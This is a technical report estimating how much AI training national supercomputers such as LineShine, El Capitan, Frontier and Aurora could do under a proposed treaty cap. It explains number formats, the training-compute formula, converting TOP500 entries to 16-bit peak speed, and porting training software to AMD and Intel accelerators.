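# How much AI training national supercomputers could do, and what they could add to a covert program

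## The machines, the number formats and the calculation

A national supercomputer is a very large, government-funded computer used mainly for scientific simulations, such as those of the climate, new materials and ageing nuclear weapons. Many recent ones can also train neural networks, because the chips that speed up their simulations are similar to those in commercial AI data centres. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by repeatedly running data through it. Some researchers want states to agree on a limit to such training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. This report considers how much of the forbidden training a state could do on its scientific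 supercomputers if it signed such an agreement and meant to break it.

The best-known public figure for these machines is their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations in high-precision arithmetic. Twice a year, the TOP500 list uses it to rank the fastest supercomputers whose owners choose to submit a result. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 and, according to TOP500 (2026), kept it in November. But experts warned in a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026) that this did not make LineShine the world's fastest computer for AI. It came fourth on a second benchmark closer to AI work, presumably HPL-MxP, which does most of its arithmetic in low precision. To estimate how much training a machine could do from its HPL speed, an analyst needs to know something about the machine and how it stores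 numbers.

### What a supercomputer is

A supercomputer is a collection of servers, called nodes, each with its own processors and memory. In most of the leading machines, a node holds one or more ordinary processors (CPUs) and several accelerators, chips that do most of the arithmetic and are usually graphics processors (GPUs). A fast network, the interconnect, joins the nodes, and training depends heavily on its speed. The usual method gives each group of accelerators its own share of the data, and after every step all the groups must add up their results before any of them can continue, so a slow network leaves chips idle. The nodes also share storage, which during a training run holds the data and the checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model that are saved periodically.

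Users normally share such a machine. They submit a job to a batch queue, stating how many nodes they want and for how many hours, and scheduling software starts the job when enough nodes are free. A training run that needs weeks usually runs as a chain of jobs, each starting from the last checkpoint of the previous one.

A commercial AI data centre has the same parts, but its owner buys chips for low-precision arithmetic and cares little about their performance in simulation. One company can also keep tens of thousands of chips on a single run for months without needing anyone else's permission. The commercial data centre is also likely to be much bigger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts 27,648 accelerators in Summit, the American laboratory machine that led the field in 2019. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 550,000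 accelerators of a far newer generation. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% to 80% over the years between. Their dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain, but there is little doubt that the companies' share rose.

Not every machine on the TOP500 is a national supercomputer. Eagle, which ranks seventh on the November 2026 list, belongs to Microsoft.

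### Number formats

A floating-point format stores each number in a fixed set of bits. One bit holds the sign, some hold an exponent, which sets how large or small the number can be, and the rest hold a fraction, which sets how precise the number is. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Using fewer bits reduces the data to move and the size of the circuits, so the same chip can do more operations per second.

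| Format | Exponent bits / fraction bits | Largest value | Exact decimal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 / 52 | about 10³⁰⁸ | about 16 |
| BF16 | 8 / 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 2 to 3 |
| FP16 | 5 / 10 | 65,504 | about 3 |
| FP8 (two variants) | 4 / 3 or 5 / 2 | 448 or 57,344 | about 1 |
| INT8 | none | 127 | whole numbers only |

Simulations need FP64 because they run in a very large number of small steps, each starting from the result of the last. Suppose a program adds 0.001 to 1 a thousand times. The right answer is 2, and FP64 gives 2 to a dozen decimal places. In BF16 the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so 1.001 rounds to 1, and after a thousand additions the total is still 1. A weather model that lost its small changes like this would be useless. Programs can imitate FP64 by combining several low-precision operations, but these methods have limits. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia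 with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* cites an investigation by the chipmaker AMD, across 11 scientific applications and benchmarks, that found such limits. AMD sells a chip with native FP64, so it has an interest in the result.

Training tolerates rounding error better. Each step uses a small random sample of the data to estimate how to adjust the parameters. That estimate is already noisy, so a little rounding error does not change it much, and later steps can correct it. But the adjustments are tiny compared with the parameters, so rounding can still erase them, like the 0.001 in the earlier example. The standard remedy is to do the multiplications in 16 bits and keep a master copy of the parameters in 32. Of the two 16-bit formats, FP16 has more digits, but very small values can fall to zero in it unless the software scales them up first. BF16 has fewer digits but covers the same range as a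 32-bit number, so programmers mostly don't need to scale values.

FP8 needs even more careful scaling, and newer accelerators run it at about twice their 16-bit speed. INT8 also uses eight bits, but it holds evenly spaced integers and is mainly used for inference, the running of a finished model. A high INT8 speed on a data sheet is therefore weak evidence about training speed.

Pilz and colleagues report that training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, and in part to 8-bit, between 2019 and early 2025. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, now describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at the major laboratories. The 16-bit speed is still the safer basis for estimates of scientific machines, because some of them have no FP8 hardware. On those that do, a capable team might get up to twice the operations that a 16-bit estimate gives. The number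 format also matters for legal limits on operations, which may count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, companies count all operations equally, whatever their precision.

### Peak speed, utilisation and the formula

Peak speed is the most operations per second that the hardware could do in a given format if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. It equals the number of chips times the peak speed per chip. Colossus, the first of the large xAI clusters, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, each with a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a total of about 2 × 10²⁰. The same calculation can catch errors in published numbers. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus's peak at over 50 times Summit's, but a footnote in their paper gives Summit 3.5 × 10¹⁹, which would make the ratio less than six. Summit's 27,648 chips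 at 125 trillion operations per second each come to 3.5 × 10¹⁸, so the footnote is ten times too high and the ratio in the text is right. Nvidia's headline figures for some chips assume sparsity, meaning that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. Ordinary training does not have this property, so those figures are twice the usable peak.

No real program reaches the peak, and how close it comes depends on the program. LineShine ran HPL at 2.198 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second), about 80% of its FP64 peak of 2.736 exaflops, according to figures in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On HPCG, a benchmark that spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory, it reached 0.022 exaflops, or 0.8% of the same peak, which was still the best HPCG result in the world.

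For training, the corresponding fraction is utilisation, which is the number of useful training operations per second divided by the peak speed in the format used. Useful operations exclude work that a program repeats only to save memory, which the European Commission also lets companies leave out of their totals. The Commission's guidelines assume 50% utilisation in a worked example for an image model on Nvidia's A100 chips, and Scher and colleagues also assume 50% when they estimate what training runs cost. Utilisation may be much lower on scientific machines.

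The European Commission has companies estimate the size of a run by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the utilisation and the duration in seconds. A scientific supercomputer needs one more factor, because the run will seldom get the whole machine:

**training compute = 16-bit peak × utilisation × share of the machine obtained × seconds**

Training compute is the total number of operations spent on the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point addition or multiplication.

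There is a second route to the same quantity, from the model instead of the machine. A dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, needs about

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much again. One of the European Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, hence 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but saw 36 trillion tokens, and it took more compute than the first, 1.3 × 10²³. A small model is no proof of a small run.

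The rule fails for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, unless one counts only the parameters in use. It also gives too low a figure when the model reads very long texts at once, because comparing every token with every other then becomes a large part of the work. The guidelines state this second limit as a requirement that the number of parameters be more than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This must be a mistake, because practically every language model would pass. In the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite for the rule, the condition is on the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For a model with a width of 16,000, the rule works for inputs well below 190,000 tokens.

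Now an example with round numbers. An imaginary machine has 10,000 accelerators, each with a 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, so its own peak is 10¹⁹. A training run reaches 30% utilisation, gets a quarter of the machine, and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10¹⁹ × 0.30 × 0.25 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

By the second rule this is enough for a dense model with 100 billion parameters and about 11 trillion tokens.

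The imaginary run comes to about a sixth of the compute in the main training run of Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which Meta put at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (The rule gives the same figure: 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens.) The whole machine, at the same utilisation, would take a little under five months to match Llama's total. Pilz and colleagues give a growth rate of 4–5 times a year for the compute behind notable models. If that rate has held, a comparable position at the frontier two years after Llama would take 16 to 25 times as much compute.

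Because the formula is a product, errors in its inputs multiply. The European Commission wants companies to estimate the compute used in their own training runs to within 30%, but an outsider estimating for someone else's machine cannot be that accurate. If an analyst knows the peak and the duration exactly, but can only place utilisation between 15% and 45% and the share between 5% and 50%, the highest estimate is thirty times the lowest. Most of that spread comes from the share, which depends on who controls the machine and has little to do with engineering.

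### The H100-equivalent

Peak speeds of 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations per second are hard to picture, so analysts often divide them by the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. One H100-equivalent is a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, and the imaginary machine above equals some 10,000 of them. The two largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks together equal about 2.1 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*.

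Epoch AI defines its own unit by 8-bit speed. For most chips, using 8-bit instead of 16-bit speed makes no difference, because speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. AMD's MI250X, the accelerator in the American supercomputer Frontier, is an exception. AMD's specifications give it 383 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and the same in INT8, so it counts as 0.39 of an H100 by 16-bit speed and 0.19 by 8-bit speed. A comparison between a supercomputer and Epoch's totals can therefore depend on which unit is used.

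A more serious weakness of the H100-equivalent is that it measures only arithmetic, so it ignores memory. IFP, an American think tank, explains that the H100 and its successor, the H200, have the same logic die. They therefore each count as one H100-equivalent, though the H200 has more and better memory and is better at inference. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* likewise calls arithmetic speed "only half the story", because a chip cannot process data before it arrives.

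The unit also ignores the links between chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index for Epoch AI that accounts for both memory and links. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold by 8-bit arithmetic (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The index is a model, and in at least one case it overestimated performance. When Epoch AI tested Nvidia's GB300 on a real language model, the chip delivered about half the predicted throughput, according to a Russian account of the work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index also covers inference on very long inputs, where memory matters most. Training depends less on memory than such inference does, but it now involves some inference itself, because developers train models partly on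 text generated by other models or by earlier versions of the same one.

Better software can speed up training on a machine without changing its count in H100-equivalents. Hardwareluxx reports that in the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, AMD's results improved by about 20% on unchanged hardware, and Nvidia's by 20 to 85% depending on the model. In the formula, these gains appear as higher utilisation, so a utilisation figure from an old training run may be too low for a team using the same machine today.

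## Converting a TOP500 entry into low-precision peak speed

The formula for training compute starts from a machine's 16-bit peak, which the TOP500 does not publish. An entry gives the HPL score (Rmax), the FP64 peak (Rpeak), the chip names, the number of "cores" and usually the power draw. For most machines, the chip names and core count are enough to work out the 16-bit peak.

The November 2026 edition has the same top ten as June's: LineShine, El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora, JUPITER Booster, HPC7, Eagle, HPC6, Fugaku and Alps. HPC6 and HPC7 belong to the Italian energy company Eni. Only 27 of the 500 systems are new, the fewest on record. The new systems relevant to this report are Hanggang (also spelled Hangang), South Korea's new national machine, in 12th place, and Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in 14th. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500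 global ranking* (2026) counts 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones, but some large Chinese machines are not on the list.

### From the entry to the peak

TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, with 9,066,176 cores and AMD MI250X accelerators. This core count includes both the CPUs' cores and the accelerators' compute units, which are the repeated blocks of arithmetic circuits inside a GPU. Each Frontier node has one 64-core CPU and four MI250Xs with 220 compute units each, for a total of 944. Dividing 9,066,176 by 944 gives exactly 9,604 nodes, and a whole number is a good sign that the analyst has understood the node correctly.

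Those nodes hold 38,416 MI250Xs. At 383 teraflops (trillion operations per second) each, the 16-bit figure from AMD, the machine's peak is

38,416 × 383 × 10¹² ≈ 1.47 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

or 14.7 exaflops, which is about 14,900 H100-equivalents.

For LineShine, the list's FP64 peak provides a second check. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), by TOP500 co-founder Jack Dongarra, lists two 304-core LX2 processors and an FP64 peak of 120.6 teraflops per node. Dividing the total core count by 608 cores per node gives 22,680 nodes, with a combined FP64 peak of 2,735 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second), almost exactly what the list shows. At 482.4 teraflops per node in FP16, the total is 10.9 exaflops, which the report rounds to 11.

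Sometimes an analyst has to calculate a chip's peak speed from the speed of its compute units. El Capitan, the supercomputer at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, uses AMD's MI300A, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one package. A presentation by AMD (2024) on the closely related MI300X gives 2,048 operations per compute unit per clock cycle at 16-bit precision. The MI300A has 228 compute units, and at the family's top clock speed of 2.1 GHz they reach 2,048 × 228 × 2.1 × 10⁹, or about 981 teraflops. El Capitan's core count implies 45,000 of these chips and a peak of 44 exaflops.

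Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is harder to convert. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,624 nodes with six Intel GPUs each. Intel's specification gives each GPU 832 teraflops in 16-bit formats and 52 in FP64, so Aurora's 16-bit peak would be 53 exaflops, more than El Capitan's. But the FP64 peak in the TOP500 list is only 186 teraflops per node, including CPUs, or at most 31 per GPU. The list's figure is evidently based on a much lower clock speed than Intel's. If 16-bit speed falls in the same proportion, Aurora's 16-bit peak is about 30 exaflops. Until someone explains the gap, an analyst should use both figures.

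Analysts need other sources for machines without a TOP500 entry. Papers by users of the new Sunway, China's successor to the Sunway TaihuLight, describe 107,520 nodes, each with one SW26010-Pro processor that reaches about 55 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic. CNIS, another Chinese machine, also has no entry that gives its chip count. Its accelerators run 16-bit arithmetic 14 to 15 times as fast as FP64, so an analyst who learned its FP64 peak could convert that to a 16-bit peak.

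The table below lists the machines in order of HPL score. 16-bit totals marked "published" come from the machine's builders, and those marked "calculated" are the number of chips multiplied by the chip maker's peak speed per chip, without sparsity. All H100-equivalents are calculated.

| Machine | HPL score (petaflops) | Main chips | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | FP8 hardware | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
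| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 45,360 LX2 | 11, published | no | 11,100 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 45,000 MI300A | 44, calculated | yes | 44,600 |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 38,416 MI250X | 14.7, calculated | no | 14,900 |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | 53, calculated; about 30 at the list's clock speed | no | 53,600; about 30,000 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1,000 | 23,536 GH200 | 23.3, calculated | yes | 23,500 |
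| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 158,976 A64FX | 2.1, calculated | no | 2,200 |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 435 | 10,400 GH200 | 10.3, calculated | yes | 10,400 |
| LUMI (Finland) | 380 | 11,912 MI250X | 4.6, calculated | no | 4,600 |
| Hanggang (South Korea) | 343 | 8,496 GH200 and H200 | 8.4, calculated | yes | 8,500 |
| Lux (US) | about 221 | about 4,030 MI355X | 10.1, calculated | yes | 10,300 |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 217 | 5,448 GH200 | 5.4, calculated | yes | 5,400 |
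| New Sunway (China) | no entry | 107,520 SW26010-Pro | 5.9, calculated | no | 6,000 |
| CNIS (China) | no entry | no count from the list | – | – | – |

The GH200 combines a CPU with an H100-generation GPU that has the same peak 16-bit speed as the H100, so a machine's number of GH200s is also its number of H100-equivalents.

### Why the HPL rank misleads

LineShine leads the TOP500, but El Capitan has four times its 16-bit peak. JUPITER has more than twice LineShine's 16-bit peak, with less than half its HPL score. If Eagle and the two Eni machines are converted the same way, LineShine ranks seventh of the top ten by 16-bit peak, just ahead of Alps.

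The cause is the ratio between a chip's 16-bit and FP64 peaks, which varies widely between designs. It is about 4 for the MI250X, the LX2, the A64FX and the SW26010-Pro. Even a chip with no special AI hardware can reach a ratio of 4, because a register that holds eight 64-bit numbers can hold thirty-two 16-bit numbers. A higher ratio means the designers added circuits for low-precision matrix multiplication. The H100 generation has a ratio of nearly 15, with 989 teraflops in 16-bit formats and about 67 in FP64. The MI300A, designed for both FP64 and low-precision work, has a ratio of 8.

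Newer chips are designed more for AI. AMD lists the MI300X at 163 teraflops in FP64 matrix arithmetic and 1,307 in FP16, a ratio of 8. HMC Tech's *AMD Instinct MI355X Full Specs* lists the MI355X, the chip in Lux, at 79 and 2,520, a ratio of 32. FP64 speed fell by half between the two chips, while 16-bit speed almost doubled. Nvidia made a similar trade when it replaced its Hopper chips with Blackwell. A country that buys such chips may rank lower on HPL than its training capacity would suggest.

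Fugaku has twice Lux's HPL score but about a tenth of its low-precision peak. Fugaku, which the Japanese institute RIKEN runs in Kobe, scores 442 petaflops on HPL, compared with about 221 for Lux. Fugaku's 158,976 processors each have a 16-bit peak of about 13.5 teraflops, so the whole machine reaches 2.1 exaflops in FP16. It has no FP8 hardware that could raise this. Lux has a little over 4,000 accelerators and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), an FP8 peak of 20 exaflops. This matches the number of chips multiplied by each chip's FP8 peak without sparsity, about 5 petaflops.

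So Lux has almost five times Fugaku's peak speed if both train in 16 bits, and more than nine times if Lux's users can train in FP8. Ranking the two by HPL would wrongly put Fugaku first for training and misjudge the ratio of their peak training speeds by a factor of nine to nineteen. Power draw is also a misleading guide. Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts during HPL, while Lux's accelerators, at 1,400 watts each, need less than 6 megawatts, excluding CPUs, network and cooling.

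Multiplying the list's FP64 peak by the chip's ratio of 16-bit to FP64 speed, without counting chips, works for LineShine and Fugaku but not for Frontier or JUPITER. For Frontier it gives 2,056 petaflops × 4, or 8.2 exaflops, which is little more than half the right answer. Frontier's chip, the MI250X, has an FP64 peak of 47.9 teraflops on its vector units and 95.7 on its matrix units. The ratio of 4 is based on the matrix peak, but the list's total for Frontier works out to only about 53 teraflops per chip. The same method underestimates JUPITER by more than a fifth. An analyst who has only an FP64 peak for a machine should first find out which FP64 peak it is.

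### HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark

A measured low-precision speed would seem better than a calculated one, and HPL-MxP provides something of the kind. Like HPL, it solves a system of *n* linear equations with *n* unknowns, written Ax = b, where A is an *n* × *n* table of coefficients. Both benchmarks split A into two triangular tables, L and U. The split takes about ⅔n³ operations, after which finding x takes only another 2n². HPL does all of this in FP64. HPL-MxP, as Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, specify it, proceeds as follows:

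1. The program generates a random A whose diagonal entries are large enough for the split to work without pivoting, the reordering of rows by which HPL keeps rounding errors from growing.
2. It splits A into L and U in low precision. A typical program does the largest part of the work in 16 bits, adds up the results in 32 bits and uses 32 bits for some smaller steps.
3. It uses L and U to get a rough solution.
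4. In FP64, it computes how far the rough solution misses b, and uses L and U again to find a correction. A method called GMRES repeats this until the answer is accurate enough, normally within a handful of iterations. A run that needs more than 50 is invalid.
5. It applies the same accuracy test to the answer as HPL does.
6. It divides ⅔n³ + 3⁄2n² by the total time, including the corrections, and reports the result as the score.

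A single equation, 7x = 22, illustrates the trick in the fourth step. Rough division of 22 by 7 gives 3.1. Multiplying back gives 21.7, which is 0.3 short of 22. Rough division of 0.3 by 7 gives 0.043, and adding this to 3.1 gives 3.143, close to the true 3.142857. The multiplication and subtraction must be accurate, but they take little computation compared with the split.

El Capitan leads the benchmark with 16.7 exaflops, followed by Aurora with 11.6, Frontier with 11.4 and LineShine with 7.92, according to TOP500. These results are 9.2, 11.5, 8.4 and 3.6 times the machines' HPL scores. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, has the highest ratio on the June 2026 list, at 24.4. A high ratio can result from weak FP64 performance as easily as from strong 16-bit performance, so it is a poor measure of how good a machine is for AI.

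HPL-MxP scores fall below 16-bit peak speed by amounts that vary between machines. Frontier and LineShine reach about three quarters of their peaks, and Fugaku, with 2.0 exaflops, reached over 90%. El Capitan reaches 38%, so although its peak is three times Frontier's, its score is less than one and a half times as high. Aurora's result came from 9,500 of its nodes and is a quarter of their peak by Intel's specification, or a little over 40% at the lower clock speed. Scores also depend on software. Goto and colleagues report that Aurora's score rose from 10.6 to 11.64 exaflops during 2024. Nodes added to the run account for under a third of the gain, and the researchers think most of the rest may come from using the CPUs' matrix units.

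The benchmark also doesn't measure training speed. It spends nearly all its time on one very large factorization, which needs less network traffic than usual because it skips pivoting. The Aurora run solved for 57.7 million unknowns and took about three hours, based on the benchmark's operation count. Training multiplies much smaller matrices, has many steps in between that depend on memory speed, and requires groups of chips to exchange results after every step for weeks. The benchmark also credits each run with a fixed number of operations, regardless of how many the program performed or in what format. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, points out in the critique *HPL MxP* that switching from FP16 to FP8 roughly doubles the score for the same problem. When FP8 submissions began to appear around November 2025, the benchmark's organisers changed the rules to require at least 16 bits.

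HPL-MxP scores are still useful for catching peak estimates that are too low. A machine cannot run faster than its peak, so its 16-bit peak must be at least as high as any valid score in the same format. The shortcut's estimate of 8.2 exaflops for Frontier is therefore too low, since Frontier scored 11.4 exaflops.

### Common errors

Some mistakes in this conversion change the answer by a few percent, and others by a factor of two or four. Two of the larger mistakes combined can make a machine look eight times as capable as it is.

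Peak speeds quoted with sparsity are twice those without it. AMD's data sheet for the MI300X lists both, and 2,615 teraflops appears as the FP16 peak with sparsity and as the FP8 peak without, so the number is ambiguous without its column heading. In the same sheet, AMD advertises 13.7 times the AI performance of the MI250X, but this compares FP8 with sparsity on the MI300X to plain FP16 on the MI250X. In FP16 without sparsity, the MI300X is 3.4 times as fast.

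Another factor of two arises because each MI250X package contains two compute dies, called GCDs, which software treats as separate GPUs, as Lockwood explains. Frontier therefore has 38,416 accelerators if we count packages and 76,832 if we count GCDs. Both counts are valid, but the 383 teraflops figure is for a whole package, and a GCD has half that speed. Multiplying 383 teraflops by the number of GCDs would wrongly double Frontier's peak to 29 exaflops. The same ambiguity affects papers about training on Frontier and LUMI, where a run on 1,024 "GPUs" may have used only 512 packages.

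INT8 figures are most misleading for LineShine, which has no FP8 hardware. Dongarra lists 1,920 trillion INT8 operations per second for each node, four times its FP16 speed, and about 40 exa-operations per second for the whole machine. Lux is faster than LineShine in the formats they would use for training, but mistaking LineShine's INT8 speed for FP8 speed would make it seem able to train twice as fast as Lux.

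CPUs can inflate an estimate based on a machine's advertised FP64 peak. KISTI, the Korean institute that runs Hanggang, advertises about 600 petaflops for the machine, which has 800 CPU-only nodes as well as its GPU nodes. Multiplying the 600 petaflops by the H100's ratio of nearly 15 would give a 16-bit peak of 8.9 exaflops instead of 8.4. Aurora's FP64 peak also includes its CPUs, which mostly coordinate the GPUs during HPL. LineShine, Fugaku and the new Sunway are different because their processors would do the training themselves.

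Node counts often conflict, though the differences are usually small. For El Capitan, Dongarra's comparison table gives 11,520 nodes in one row and 11,424 in another, while the TOP500 core count implies 11,250. Which count is used changes the calculated peak by about 2%. Some counts include only the nodes used in a particular run. For example, several of LineShine's scientific applications used 20,480 nodes, about 10% fewer than the machine has. Aurora's TOP500 entry can also be misleading, because its core count covers all 10,624 nodes although the HPL run used only 9,234.

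Checking conflicting node counts against a machine's GPU total can sometimes show which is right. Lockwood's *KISTI 6* gives Hanggang 2,084 nodes in total, but also lists 2,048 nodes with GH200s and 20 with H200s. KISTI reports 8,496 GPUs. With four GH200s or eight H200s per node, 2,084 GH200 nodes and 20 H200 nodes would have 8,336 + 160 = 8,496 GPUs, which matches KISTI's count. Using 2,048 GH200 nodes instead would leave the total 144 GPUs short, so that figure is almost certainly a typo with two digits swapped.

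## Porting training software to AMD and Intel accelerators

The American machines converted above (El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and Lux) all use AMD or Intel accelerators, but developers wrote most training software first for Nvidia's chips, using Nvidia's CUDA programming tools and libraries. AMD's counterpart to CUDA is ROCm, and Intel's is oneAPI, where GPUs are called XPUs. A machine can use more of its 16-bit peak for training if the software has been ported well to its accelerators, though other factors also matter.

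The main layers of that software are:

| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework back end | PyTorch on CUDA | PyTorch on ROCm | PyTorch on XPU |
| Matrix and attention kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN, FlashAttention | hipBLASLt, MIOpen, FlashAttention ports | oneMKL, oneDNN |
| Compiler | CUDA compiler, Triton | HIP compiler, Triton | DPC++ |
| Communication library | NCCL | RCCL | oneCCL |
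| Parallel-training framework | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | ports of both | Optimus, among others |
| Checkpointing | PyTorch | PyTorch | PyTorch |

### Framework, kernels and compiler

Researchers usually write a model in PyTorch, a Python library. When the model needs a matrix multiplication, PyTorch's back end starts a kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator. PyTorch now works well on both AMD and Intel chips. *PyTorch on Frontier*, a guide from OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that runs Frontier, recommends a ready-made package of PyTorch 2.10 with ROCm 7.1.1, which users can install with a single command. *Aurora* (Allcock et al., 2025) reports that the Aurora supercomputer natively supports PyTorch and the Hugging Face libraries, which many developers use to train language models.

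Supercomputers with Nvidia chips can also need extra software work before training can start. Summit had Nvidia GPUs, but current PyTorch packages did not support its IBM CPUs. According to *RedPajama* (2024), a team that trained language models there had to compile PyTorch from scratch and build its own training software around it.

Getting kernels to run fast is harder than getting them to run. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (Yin, Bose and colleagues, 2024) tested many shapes (numbers and widths of layers) for a model with about a billion parameters. Speed ranged from 58 to 76 teraflops per GCD (half an MI250X), so a team that picks a poor shape can lose almost a quarter of its speed. The fastest shapes were mostly those that fitted the chip's matrix units, and the best result was about 40% of peak.

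Attention, the step in which a language model compares tokens with each other, has its own kernels. The most widely used, FlashAttention, does this comparison in small blocks to reduce traffic to the chip's main memory. Because this method depends on hardware details, AMD chips needed their own version. A survey by Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, lists ROCm versions of both FlashAttention and its successor. Yin and colleagues connected an early version to GPT-NeoX, an open-source training framework. The only other changes to the framework they report are translating some CUDA kernels and adding an optimizer suited to large batches.

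An Intel team found that standard code was slow on Aurora for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*). The team wrote its own kernels, which made training 1.7 times as fast for a model with 7 billion parameters and 1.5 times as fast for one with 220 billion.

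The most detailed recent account of AMD's kernels and compilers comes from Meta, which trains models on both AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's B200. AMD's tools translate CUDA code into HIP, AMD's dialect, largely automatically. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that fix what remains by compiling the code, reading the error messages and trying again until it builds.

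Translated code can still be very slow. The MI350X has eight compute dies, and when thousands of threads update the same number, the dies must coordinate every update. Kernels with many such updates can take over ten times as long as on the B200. Zhang and colleagues made one such kernel more than four times as fast by first adding up the changes within each block of threads. Matrix multiplications also took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as on the B200, and the kernels that PyTorch's compiler generates for transformers, the usual design for language models, were 30% slower.

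Porting can also change the results of calculations. The MI350X has no hardware for TF32, a reduced-precision format that Nvidia chips support, so AMD's software emulates it with three BF16 multiplications. Retraining a known model is one way to check whether such differences matter. Vooturi and colleagues did this on Aurora, using the design and dataset of OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their model averaged 67.0% on nine benchmarks after one pass through the data, compared with 68.5% for the original after 1.3 passes. A serious numerical fault would probably have caused a larger gap.

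### Communication over Slingshot

The communication library has caused the worst documented problems. It carries out collective operations, in which all the accelerators in a group exchange data. In an all-reduce, the accelerators add up their results and each receives the total. In an all-gather, each contributes a piece and receives all the pieces. In a reduce-scatter, they add up their results but each receives only part of the total. Frontier and Aurora run these operations between nodes over HPE's Slingshot network.

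By default, AMD's communication library, RCCL, sent data across Frontier's Slingshot network by TCP/IP, the ordinary internet protocol, instead of using Slingshot's faster software. *Enhancing PyTorch Performance on Frontier with the RCCL OFI-Plugin* (Wu and Stock, 2024) reports that an all-reduce ran at 136 gigabytes per second within one node but at only 8 across two. A plugin that connects RCCL to Slingshot's software raised the two-node speed to 57, and letting the network read GPU memory directly raised it to 109. The time for a short training test of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, fell from 1,126 seconds to 568 on 16 nodes. A second model, BigBird, gained almost nothing, so the slowdown depends heavily on how much a model communicates.

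Direct access to GPU memory could make jobs on more than 256 nodes hang or crash, and one hang stops the whole run. OLCF's current guide still tells users to build the plugin and to change a setting that could otherwise cause a deadlock between RCCL and the network software. Livermore's *PyTorch AMD systems quickstart guide* offers a faster RCCL setting that slows MPI, the standard communication library for simulations.

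RCCL also scales badly. *The Big Send-off* (Singh, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this to RCCL's ring algorithm, in which each GCD passes data to its neighbour until every piece has gone all the way round. With 2,048 GCDs, that takes 2,047 steps. Recursive doubling, in which each GCD doubles the data it holds at every step, takes only 11.

The researchers wrote a replacement library that uses RCCL within nodes and recursive doubling between them. It sends traffic between nodes through MPI, which *HiCCL* (Hidayetoglu and colleagues, 2024) also found preferable on Frontier above 256 nodes. On 2,048 GCDs, the replacement was up to 168 times as fast as RCCL for reduce-scatter, but only 6.5 times as fast for the largest messages. Training models with 7 and 13 billion parameters became 3.3 to 4.9 times as fast. With RCCL, a training step had taken longer on 1,024 GCDs than on 512.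 The test was hard because, at 2,048 GCDs, each one had only about 2,000 tokens to process per step. A larger model or batch would give the chips more work between exchanges.

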